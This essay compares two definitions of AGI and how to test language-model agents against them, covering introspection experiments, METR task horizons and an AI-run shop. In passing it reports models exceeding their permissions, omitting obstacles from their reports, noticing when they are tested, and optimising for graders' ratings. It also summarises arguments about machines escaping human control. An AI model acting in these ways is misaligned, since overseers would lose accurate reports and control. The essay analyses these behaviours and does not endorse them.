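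The two claims are compatible, because "every" allows a comparison without a single scale. If *m*ᵢ is the machine's ability in dimension *i* and *h*ᵢ is the human ability, Russell's condition is that *m*ᵢ ≥ *h*ᵢ for every relevant *i*. This doesn't require deciding how much memory is worth how much planning. Legg and Hutter's formula does need such weights, and changing them can reverse a ranking. But Russell's condition can't rank mixed cases, such as a machine that is far ahead of people in 99 dimensions and slightly behind in one.

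The condition does imply a date. A system might match people at arithmetic in year 1, chess in year 5, proving theorems in year 20 and looking after a toddler in year 30. It would first meet the definition in year 30, but by then it would have been ahead at arithmetic for decades, so it would be strange to call that the year when machines became as intelligent as people. Russell likewise writes that by the time AI is general across all branches of thought, it will almost certainly far exceed people in many of them, because computers have so much more speed, memory and capacity to take in information, so a system that only just met the definition would be superhuman in most respects.

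He adds that direct comparisons with humans will by then be "meaningless". He probably means overall comparisons, since he goes on to compare particular abilities himself. Taken literally, the remark would also undermine the definition he gave the Senate a year later.

A more serious weakness is that the date depends on how finely one divides human ability. A critic who treats every regional dialect or craft as its own dimension can always find one more in which people are ahead. Only the word "relevant" prevents this, and Russell doesn't say who decides what is relevant.

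The definition also does not explain what generality is. In the 2020 debate Russell complained that most definitions of generality amount to saying humans are general because they can do all the things humans can do, which he called "sort of a tautology". His later definition has much the same problem. In the debate he also sketched another approach that starts from Go, where machines already make superhuman decisions. A Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, has a couple of hundred legal moves at a time and finishes after a couple of hundred turns. Researchers can relax these restrictions one by one and see whether they can keep the decisions as good. This would measure generality without reference to people, but Russell said the notion still needed work.

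### Why the definition is so demanding

Part of the reason is the economic gain Russell expects from AGI. He calculates that giving everyone on Earth a living standard considered respectable in rich countries would raise the world's annual output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. He says this would require no new inventions, only systems general enough to apply existing knowledge everywhere without many specialists and subcontractors. A system with gaps in its abilities would still need some of those specialists.

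Russell's larger concern is control. He told the Senate that his research over the previous decade had focused on how people can keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Since he also defines intelligence by the achievement of objectives, a machine that outdid people in every relevant dimension would, almost by definition, have more power than they do. Russell doesn't spell out why "every" matters, but as long as people are clearly better at something important, such as planning over many years, they have an advantage to use if a machine gets out of hand. They would have no such advantage over a system that met his definition. In 2017 he asked people to imagine being a gorilla and to consider whether its ancestors should have produced humans.

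Russell thinks machines could be dangerous without wanting to dominate, because people will always leave something out of the objectives they supply. He told Pinker that no list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A machine that pursues an incomplete list will tend to push whatever is missing to extremes if that helps it achieve the rest. A more capable machine will be better at this and at preventing anyone from interfering.

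Pinker replied that a system which cured cancer by giving people tumours to experiment on would be stupid, not superintelligent. Russell answered that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish, and much of their disagreement comes from this difference over the word's meaning. A machine that matched people in every dimension would presumably understand what they wanted as well as other people do, but Russell's definition does not guarantee that it would do what they wanted. Russell therefore thinks the usual account of intelligence, though reasonable for people, is the wrong goal for building machines. He proposes machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, which would give them a reason to let people switch them off.

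A machine could also become dangerous before it met the definition. Russell noted in 2023 that AI systems could already send email, buy goods and hire people, so they didn't need a body to do great harm. The Hindustan Times reports that in November 2026 he said AGI has several "functional meanings", including whether a system could take over human work and whether it is smart enough to take over the world. A system might be able to take over the world without being able to do every human task, such as cooking dinner for a hundred guests.

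## Turning the two definitions into tests of a particular system

To turn either definition into a test, one must decide which tasks to set, how much failure to tolerate, and how much time and computing power to allow. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim to AGI is undefined until its author specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources that includes calls to outside tools. The frequency of tasks matters because the same booking agent might succeed on 95 per cent of trips when most are weekend breaks and on 60 per cent when most need visas.

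Majumdar also argues that no program could correctly certify every possible AGI. People can still gather good evidence about one system, just as a programmer can sometimes tell that a particular program will run forever, despite Turing's theorem.

Each requirement has a weak reading and a strong one that adds to it. The choice between them therefore changes the result only when a system meets the weak reading but not the strong one, which is often the case for today's language models.

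### The requirements of the 2007 definition

On the weak reading of self-understanding, a system can judge fairly accurately what it can do and acts on that judgement. Suppose an evaluator asks a booking agent, before each of 100 trips, whether it expects to fail. It predicts failure on 25 trips and fails on 16 of them (64 per cent), compared with 4 of the other 75 (about 5 per cent). The evaluator should also ask for predictions from someone who has read the requests but never seen the agent work. If that person does equally well, the agent can identify difficult trips but may have no information about its own abilities. The predictions also have to affect what the agent does, for example by making it double-check the flagged trips.

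The strong reading also requires the system to understand why it acts as it does. Its explanations would have to match what researchers find when they alter its inputs or internal workings. Some would also require consciousness, for which there is no agreed test. The weak reading is better because the definition requires only a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding. The strong reading might also exclude people, since they often give mistaken reasons for their own choices.

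Autonomous self-control can mean carrying out a given goal unaided, or choosing and revising one's own goals. To test the first, an evaluator sets long tasks, introduces surprises such as a hotel selling out, and counts how often a person has to step in. The system in Halperin's playlist transfer would fail, because it needed three hours of babysitting. To test the second, the evaluator leaves the system running with no task. The system passes if it takes up projects and drops those that go badly, for reasons that nobody wrote into its instructions or harness.

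The two readings are closer than they look. In his 2022 essay, Russell points out that people organise their behaviour in levels. Someone who has decided to write an essay chooses between writing the introduction and reading more, and eventually chooses words and keystrokes. An agent with a sufficiently general goal also has to set most of its smaller goals itself. People don't clearly choose their ultimate goals either, since Pennachin and Goertzel list food, water, sex, survival and status among the goals of organisms. But carrying out a goal unaided is not enough, because a thermostat does that. A sensible test is to give the system a broad goal and see whether it chooses its own subgoals and revises them when they stop working. This fits Pennachin and Goertzel's view that people should supply general goals and let the system learn how to control itself.

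The third requirement, solving varied complex problems in varied contexts, is easy to meet if "contexts" means subjects. A system that answered typed exam questions on law, medicine and physics would qualify. On the strong reading, the settings must also differ, so the same system would have to be able to, for example, use a web browser, negotiate and work with a laboratory's records, including when nobody has spelled out the problem.

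The strong reading is better here because the definition mentions variety of problems and variety of contexts separately, and the weak reading makes the second phrase redundant. The editors also used unpredictability to explain why chess programs aren't generally intelligent, since a chess program's world consists only of arrangements of a few kinds of piece. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, which mostly reward performance on well-specified tasks. Fletcher and Khan think human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is incomplete.

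The definition doesn't specify how complex the problems must be. Voss (2002), in the essay that became his chapter of the 2007 book, concentrated on ability at "roughly animal level", so at least one contributor was willing to study general intelligence well below the human level. A stricter judge could require problems that trained adults find hard. The editors declined to measure intelligence against humans, which favours the lower threshold, but the choice hardly affects LLMs because they solve many of the harder problems too.

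For the learning requirement, the weak reading accepts in-context learning. To test this, an evaluator invents a card game, gives the model the rules and sees whether it plays well. The strong reading requires the skill to last. After the model has practised, the evaluator clears the conversation, waits, and tests it again on both the game and older skills, comparing it with a copy that never practised. Majumdar's formal treatment of learning similarly compares an agent that has prior exposure to tasks with one that doesn't.

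Both versions need a new kind of problem. Pennachin and Goertzel quote a textbook that calls an automaton intelligent if, after training, it takes the correct action on unseen data from the same context. They reply that existing programs were intelligent only in this limited sense. When a model that has seen thousands of card games learns another, that is closer to what the textbook describes than to entering what Wang and Goertzel later called "fundamentally new areas".

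Goertzel and Pennachin probably wanted lasting learning, so the strong reading is fairer, but it leaves open whether saved notes count. The evaluator can run the agent with its notes and again after deleting them. If the results differ, the notes hold what it learned. Whether the system has learned then depends on whether the notes are part of it, and the definition doesn't settle that.

### The requirements of Russell's definition

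Russell's phrase "human capabilities" does not specify which humans. Fletcher and Khan list the candidates: the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, an average, or all of humanity. Majumdar doubts that any of these can be made precise, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools.

The weak reading compares the machine with an ordinary adult, and an evaluator could apply it by testing a representative sample of adults. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar baseline. The organisation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This median leaves out people who gave up, so it is somewhat more demanding than one that included everyone tested. The strong reading compares the machine with leading specialists, or with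 teams of them. Russell's examples of world champions and the LIGO observatory favour the strong reading. The weak reading is still useful, because a system that loses to ordinary adults at something important fails under both.

"Every relevant dimension" can also be read in two ways. Russell told CNN (2023) that general-purpose systems could quickly learn to perform well wherever "the human intellect is relevant", which suggests that only mental abilities count. On the strong reading, physical work counts too. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes one test of physical work, the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. The reading that best fits Russell's texts requires a system to be able to control a body but not to have one,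 so an evaluator would connect the system to capable robot hands and give it the coffee test.

The evaluator should fix the list of dimensions before seeing any results. One starting point is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which divides human cognition into broad abilities and many narrower ones, such as associative memory and spatial scanning. Most major individually administered intelligence tests draw on the theory, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) used it to assess GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the theory describes differences between people, so it may leave out things that nearly everyone does well, and the evaluator would need to add some. Two plausible additions are making decisions over long timescales and building up knowledge by using it, both of which Russell named in 2022 as areas where AI still needed breakthroughs.

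A counterexample should be a gap that reappears on new tasks of the same kind and that matters to somebody's objectives, because a single wrong answer doesn't show that a system falls short on a whole dimension. A good average on a mixed set of tasks can hide such a gap. Majumdar describes "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which a system's performance collapses, and shows that a small change in the mix of tasks can expose the system to them.

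### Whether either definition implies the other

Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition doesn't require human-level ability. The sentence in which Russell defines AGI doesn't mention autonomy, although he writes elsewhere of systems acting autonomously. So it isn't obvious whether a machine that met Russell's definition would also have to meet Goertzel and Pennachin's.

Suppose that self-knowledge, self-direction and learning all count as relevant dimensions. A machine that meets Russell's definition then has at least human ability in each. People presumably meet the 2007 definition, since Goertzel and Pennachin treated human intelligence as their example of general intelligence, so human ability in each is at least what that definition requires. The machine therefore meets those requirements too, and the same argument covers solving varied problems. Any machine that met Russell's definition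 would then meet the 2007 one.

The argument fails if one of those abilities isn't relevant. In Russell's account, an ability matters if it helps a system achieve its objectives. Self-knowledge, learning and choosing good subgoals all do. Self-knowledge, for example, lets a surgeon who has never performed an operation refer the patient to someone who has. Choosing one's ultimate objectives is different, because it changes what counts as success, and Russell writes that the objectives machines pursue are "typically provided by us". His definition therefore implies the 2007 one if self-control means pursuing a broad goal independently, but not if it means choosing one's own ultimate objectives.

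The converse fails on any reasonable reading, because a machine whose abilities all lie between *r* and *h* meets the 2007 definition but not Russell's. A judge can therefore consistently find that a system meets only the 2007 definition. If the judge finds that it meets only Russell's, either the evidence must contain a mistake or the judge must be using the more demanding meaning of self-control.

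Four invented systems show how the definitions come apart.

| Invented system | 2007 definition | Russell's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Fails: one kind of problem and no learning | Fails: ahead of people only at arithmetic |
| Self-directed learner at animal level | Passes, if the problems an animal solves are complex enough | Fails: behind people at most things |
| Superhuman question-answerer with no initiative | Fails: no self-control | Fails, if acting independently is a relevant dimension |
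| Agents that do all office work but can't cook a meal | Pass, if they know their limits and keep learning | Depends on why they can't cook |

The second system might be a robot about as clever as a crow, which finds its own way around, learns where to recharge and stops trying doors that never open. Many people would hesitate to call it AGI, which suggests that they have a human standard in mind. The 2007 definition leaves that standard out by design.

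The question-answerer gives better answers than any expert but does nothing else. Because a person has to act on each answer and think of the next question, it fails even the weak reading of self-control. A machine that carried out any task from start to finish, but only on request, would pass the weak reading and fail the strong one. Russell's definition would include the question-answerer only if the relevant dimensions were limited to knowledge and reasoning, but his remarks on autonomy count against that limit.

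The office agents' work is varied enough to satisfy the 2007 definition, which doesn't require any particular subject. Under Russell's definition, their inability to cook would count against them only if they still couldn't cook when given good robot hands. They might also fail Russell's test on tasks outside office work, such as teaching a toddler or settling a quarrel between neighbours.

### Which system is on trial

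The smallest system that could be tested is the model's weights alone, which by definition fail the learning requirement on its strong reading. That result is correct but not very informative, because nobody uses the weights without software. Russell wrote in 2023 that LLMs were "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle" and noted that many laboratories were using them as components of agents.

Testing a chatbot, the more familiar kind of system, mostly measures the limits of a chat window. If the same model could book the trip when connected to a browser, the chatbot's failure to book it would be weak evidence of how far the technology had come.

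At the other extreme, the system being tested could be everything a company owns. Russell defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, and he includes corporations and nations. But a corporation can already do whatever its employees can do, so OpenAI would have come close to meeting his definition of AGI before it trained any models. Without the employees, only a collection of products is left. Unless those products share knowledge and work together, they are a bundle of separate programs, which Goertzel and Pennachin did not count as general.

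The remaining candidate, a model in a harness with tools and memory, is the best choice. It perceives and acts, it can keep what it learns, and it is one system that an evaluator can run repeatedly. It also resembles a human worker with a notebook and a computer. Part of its performance comes from the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. ARC Prize described the results when Astra could also write and run its own code during the games as the "combined performance of the model and its tools".

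An evaluator who tests a model with a harness has to name the model version and the harness, and use the same pair for every requirement. The agent may run many copies of itself if the harness allows it, but the evaluator has to record any help from people. An unreleased model can also be tested, though outsiders then have to rely on the evidence its owner chooses to publish.

### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

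A result from September 2026 shows how easily one system's achievement can be credited to another. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite while its total energy stays finite. A smooth force sets a fluid at rest moving, and the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out. The centre of the vortex shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the total energy finite.

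According to OpenAI, an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" found the proof. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Clay problems, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in some 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and later switched them to a newer version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect and pass on the most useful ideas from each group. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT‑6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising and checking it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

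News reports often credited Astra. UNN's *ChatGPT 6 claims to have solved one of the millennium’s major mathematical* attributed the solution to "ChatGPT 6 Astra". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) did the same in its opening lines but later reported that an unreleased model had solved the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credited AI in the headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary. These attributions are each partly right, but they support different conclusions about AGI.

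For an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the result is evidence that it can formalise a difficult proof, but not that it could have found one. The AGI Society made the same distinction when it assessed the claims about Astra. For the internal model, the result is strong evidence of mathematical ability and weaker evidence of self-control. The agents worked for days and produced the decisive ideas, but people chose the problems, decided when to abandon the others and carried ideas between groups. ETV Bharat quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts comparing the staff's role to that of "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". An evaluator could find out how much this mattered by running the same agents again without staff carrying ideas between groups.

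Some of the credit may belong outside OpenAI. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, with extensive help from Codex and Anthropic's Claude. The rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort were about their work. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It recognises their priority on a version of the problem without viscosity.

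### Common errors

An evaluator can also credit one system with another's achievement when testing a single product. If the evaluator takes the best score from each of five harnesses and combines them, the result describes an agent that nobody has built.

Another error is to change definitions partway through an argument. Someone might argue that an agent is AGI because it learns unfamiliar games and directs its own work, and then that most jobs are about to disappear because AGI can do anything people can do. The first step uses the 2007 definition and the second uses Russell's. Critics can make the same mistake in reverse by conceding that an agent meets the 2007 definition and then denying that it is AGI because it can't make coffee.

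People also mistake a good average for success in "every" dimension. Majumdar's formal treatment distinguishes a system's average performance across tasks from the level it reaches on all but a chosen small share of them. The second measure gets closer to "every" as that share shrinks. The AGI Society describes an intermediate standard from the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. That is reasonable for a looser definition, but under Russell's, failing the other two could be enough to rule a system out.

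## Whether language models have self-understanding and autonomous self-control

A language model's description of its own thinking is weak evidence about that thinking. Models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts, and developers also train them on how to answer questions about their inner workings, so a fluent answer may not correspond to anything in the network. To check such answers, researchers need cases in which they already know the correct answer.

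### Planted concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created cases of this kind at Anthropic, in work that first appeared in 2025. As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, and particular patterns in them correspond to particular concepts. Lindsey took the pattern for a known concept, such as bread, and added it to the activations while the model was handling an unrelated conversation. The model then had to answer whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In control trials, Lindsey injected nothing.

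According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 flagged the injection in about 20 per cent of trials, and less sophisticated models did much worse. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), reports a false-alarm rate of about zero for both models.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials with an injection and 100 without. A model with these rates reports an injection 20 times and is right every time. It reports nothing in the other 180 trials and is right in 100 of them, or 56 per cent, which is only slightly better than chance. Guessing can't explain the result, because a model that guessed "yes" a fifth of the time would also report an injection in about 20 of the trials without one.

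A model could name a planted concept without any access to its own state, because a planted pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely to come out. The pattern has no such link to the idea of having received an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an argument that this makes detection the strongest existing test of whether a self-report depends on the state it describes. Lindsey also thought detection the most interesting part of the result, and told the publication Transformer that the ability "emerged without training".

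Other researchers have since reproduced detection in models whose weights anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that these models can detect that something is wrong even when they can't reliably identify it. The models tend to name common, concrete things, such as an apple, regardless of what the researchers planted. *Latent Introspection* (2026) examined the probabilities behind the answers as well as the answers, and found signs of detection that didn't appear in the written answers. In all three models it tested, the signal weakened toward the final layer, so some of what the network detects may never appear in the text.

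Training can make a model much better at detecting injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa did this by slightly adjusting a model's weights. The model then detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms, and correctly named 71.2 per cent of concepts that weren't used in that training.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections and examines what that detection consists of. A model might represent its own states and use that representation to answer. Or the injection might make its processing irregular, and the model might respond to the irregularity without representing its own states. The second kind of detection would not show self-understanding, just as a warning light that responds to an engine fault does not show that a car understands itself.

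The second explanation fits the misnamed apples well. It also fits an experiment in *Latent Introspection* where models that could detect injections couldn't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the text they were reading. It could account for the trials in which Claude named the right concept, because the planted pattern makes the model more likely to produce that word anyway. The experiments therefore establish that some self-reports depend on what is happening inside the network, which was in doubt before 2025, but not that the model has a picture of itself.

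### Knowing its own limits

A system could fail every one of these trials and still meet the weak reading of self-understanding, since knowing what it can and can't do doesn't require noticing planted thoughts. Researchers have trained some of this practical self-knowledge into models. In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and in 2025 Plunkett and colleagues gave models certain preferences and then trained them to report those preferences more accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* sets both studies aside because such training may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. That objection is fair against a claim about introspection, but it has less force under the 2007 definition, which doesn't rule out self-knowledge that developers build in.

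The evidence from products is mixed. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Astra had identified the missing fact that the rest of the work depended on, but this is a single example that OpenAI chose to publish.

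OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when run without OpenAI's product safeguards, while Astra never did. A model that stops at an impossible task may have recognised a limit, but a trained habit of staying within bounds would produce the same score.

The next release did worse in one respect. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. That suggests the models usually had the information and left it out, since telling a model to mention obstacles does little if it hasn't noticed any, although the instructions might also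 have prompted the models to check their work again. Either way, the omission can mislead users, for example when a traveller is told that a trip is booked but not that the hotel's payment page never loaded.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. To do this, a model has to combine clues in its current input with general knowledge, such as that it is an AI system and that developers test AI systems. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document that accompanies the release, records more signs of this than before. This is real knowledge about the model's own situation, but it may not be very deep. Test scenarios often look contrived, with an invented company and a temptation that is easy to act on, and a model can learn to recognise them as it does other familiar kinds of text.

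Models can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some of its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. When models can recognise tests, other results also become harder to trust. If Astra can tell that an impossible task is a test, its perfect score for staying within bounds may overstate how reliably it stays within them in ordinary use.

On the weak reading, the best current agents probably have a reasonable degree of self-understanding. They can notice what is missing from a request and often act on it, which is more than Goertzel and Pennachin saw in the programs of their day. They do not meet the strong reading, which also requires a system to understand why it acts as it does. Without special training, the best result in the injection experiments was one detection in five. Newer models may do better, as the more capable models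 in Lindsey's tests did, but the doubt about what detection consists of would remain.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Autonomous self-control, in its weak sense, means carrying out a broad goal without help, including choosing the steps and changing them when they fail. The best-known measure of something like this comes from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

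METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the average of their successful times (a geometric mean) as the length of the task. Then it runs an AI agent six times on each task. Agents mostly succeed at tasks that are short for people and mostly fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each length:

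p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the agent's chance of success is 80 per cent.

The 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is about 16 hours, a figure Marcus tries to put in perspective in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Naam gives the model's 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. These figures give *b* = 1. On that curve, the model would succeed at two thirds of eight-hour tasks and one third of 32-hour tasks.

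Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for 16 hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so the agent doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every 16-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

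Long tasks are relevant to self-control because they can't be split into independent pieces, so an agent has to direct its own work to finish one. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, in which each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

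Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra time horizons of 12 hours at 50 per cent success and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's published figures don't confirm this, because its list as updated on 8 May 2026 predates Astra. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Huxiu's figures would also place Astra, a September release, well below Mythos Preview. Huxiu may have attached an older model's result to Astra, so it is safer to leave those figures out of the judgement.

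### How far to trust the horizons

Even METR's own figures are rough. Cotra, who works there, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein, also of METR, as saying "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." One reason is a shortage of tasks that the best agents can't do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

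*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so advancing from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

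The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The rate of improvement is much more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR estimates that the horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

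Marcus objects that a system that succeeds half the time isn't reliable. On the Mythos Preview curve, 95 per cent reliability would limit the agent to tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99 per cent to tasks of about 10 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, a company that wanted an agent to run its payroll would care more about the 10 minutes than the 16 hours. The 2007 definition is less strict, because it doesn't set a level of reliability, and people who do complex work fail at some of it too.

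The tasks are also tidier than most work, since METR chooses ones with a clear goal and a result that a program can check. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks test whether a model can judge the quality of its own work when no program can check it, a part of self-control that tidier tasks leave out.

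### Agents at work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

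These rates are far below METR's curve for Mythos Preview, on which an agent should complete 84 per cent of three-hour tasks. Part of the difference may be that METR times people who are new to a project, whereas staff who know it well can be up to ten times faster, by an estimate that Naam cites. If three hours of an OpenAI researcher's work would take a newcomer 19 hours, the same curve gives 46 per cent, which matches OpenAI's figure.

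This can't be the whole explanation, though. Naam calculates that at 80 per cent reliability, agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes a generous adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools. Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours is 15 times the OpenAI figure and about 27 times the Google figure, so even a tenfold difference in speed leaves a gap. Real work seems to contain many small tasks that agents fail for reasons that don't come up in a tidy benchmark.

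Even so, OpenAI's figures are strong evidence for the weak reading of self-control. Its agents finish nearly half of a set of tasks without human intervention, and each task would take a researcher a morning.

### A shop with an AI manager

The tasks at METR and OpenAI last hours or days. Andon Labs, a start-up that studies how autonomous AI behaves in the real world, has given AI agents much longer tasks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, traces the project to a machine that Andon Labs installed at Anthropic's San Francisco office in about mid-2025, with an AI agent running the business. In spring 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in the same city, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna.

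KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave the AI agent Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Beyond that, Luna could "do whatever it wanted with it", Andon Labs wrote in a blog post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna designed the shop, chose the stock, set the prices, posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) lists the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI among its picks.

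Besides the candles, the early mistakes included muddled staff schedules. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely. Huxiu reports that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. The founders' interviews date from the early weeks, so the size of the loss comes from Huxiu's report. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, co-founder Axel Backlund said the aim was to understand how AI models behave in situations he expects to become common.

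If the figure is right, Luna lost about $15,500 a month, and the remaining $38,000 would last roughly another ten weeks at that rate. A loss in the first four months doesn't prove much, because new shops often lose money and nobody ran a second shop with the same budget and a human manager. The unpaid rent is stronger evidence, because rent is fixed and predictable, and a manager who was adjusting plans to results would cut orders before missing it. The profit forecast is also weak evidence against self-understanding, since people who knew Luna's abilities judged its prospects more accurately than Luna did.

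Given one broad goal, Luna nevertheless worked out for itself that a shop needs stock, prices and staff, and then arranged all three. In Goertzel and Pennachin's account, the SOAR program could not do this. Luna operated autonomously for months, though it sometimes managed poorly.

### Goals that come from someone else

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it is self-control, because the owners decided that the shop should make a profit. Business Standard similarly describes Astra as working "largely on its own once given a goal". On this view, an agent resembles a very good tool, since it may choose only how to pursue a goal that somebody else set.

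The usual reply is that people also work toward goals that others set. A shop owner tells the manager to make a profit, and nobody concludes that the manager lacks self-control. Goertzel and Pennachin likewise planned for Novamente to work toward goals set by others.

The comparison with a manager has limits. A manager applied for her job, could have turned it down, can argue with the owner about whether profit should come first, and has plans of her own outside work. A language model produces nothing until software calls it. A developer could write a harness that calls the model every hour and tells it to do whatever it thinks best. The model would no doubt start something, but the developer would have decided that it should.

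People don't choose their basic wants either, but they can weigh them against one another and sometimes give one up, as hunger strikers do. To match that, an agent would have to be able to revise its goal, for example by concluding that the shop should close and persuading the owners, instead of only finding new ways to sell candles.

Agents sometimes pursue things that nobody asked for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often misses what the user wanted and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is better evidence of poor self-control than of the model having its own goals, because the habit most likely comes from training that rewarded high ratings, and the model keeps it up even when it gets in the way of the task.

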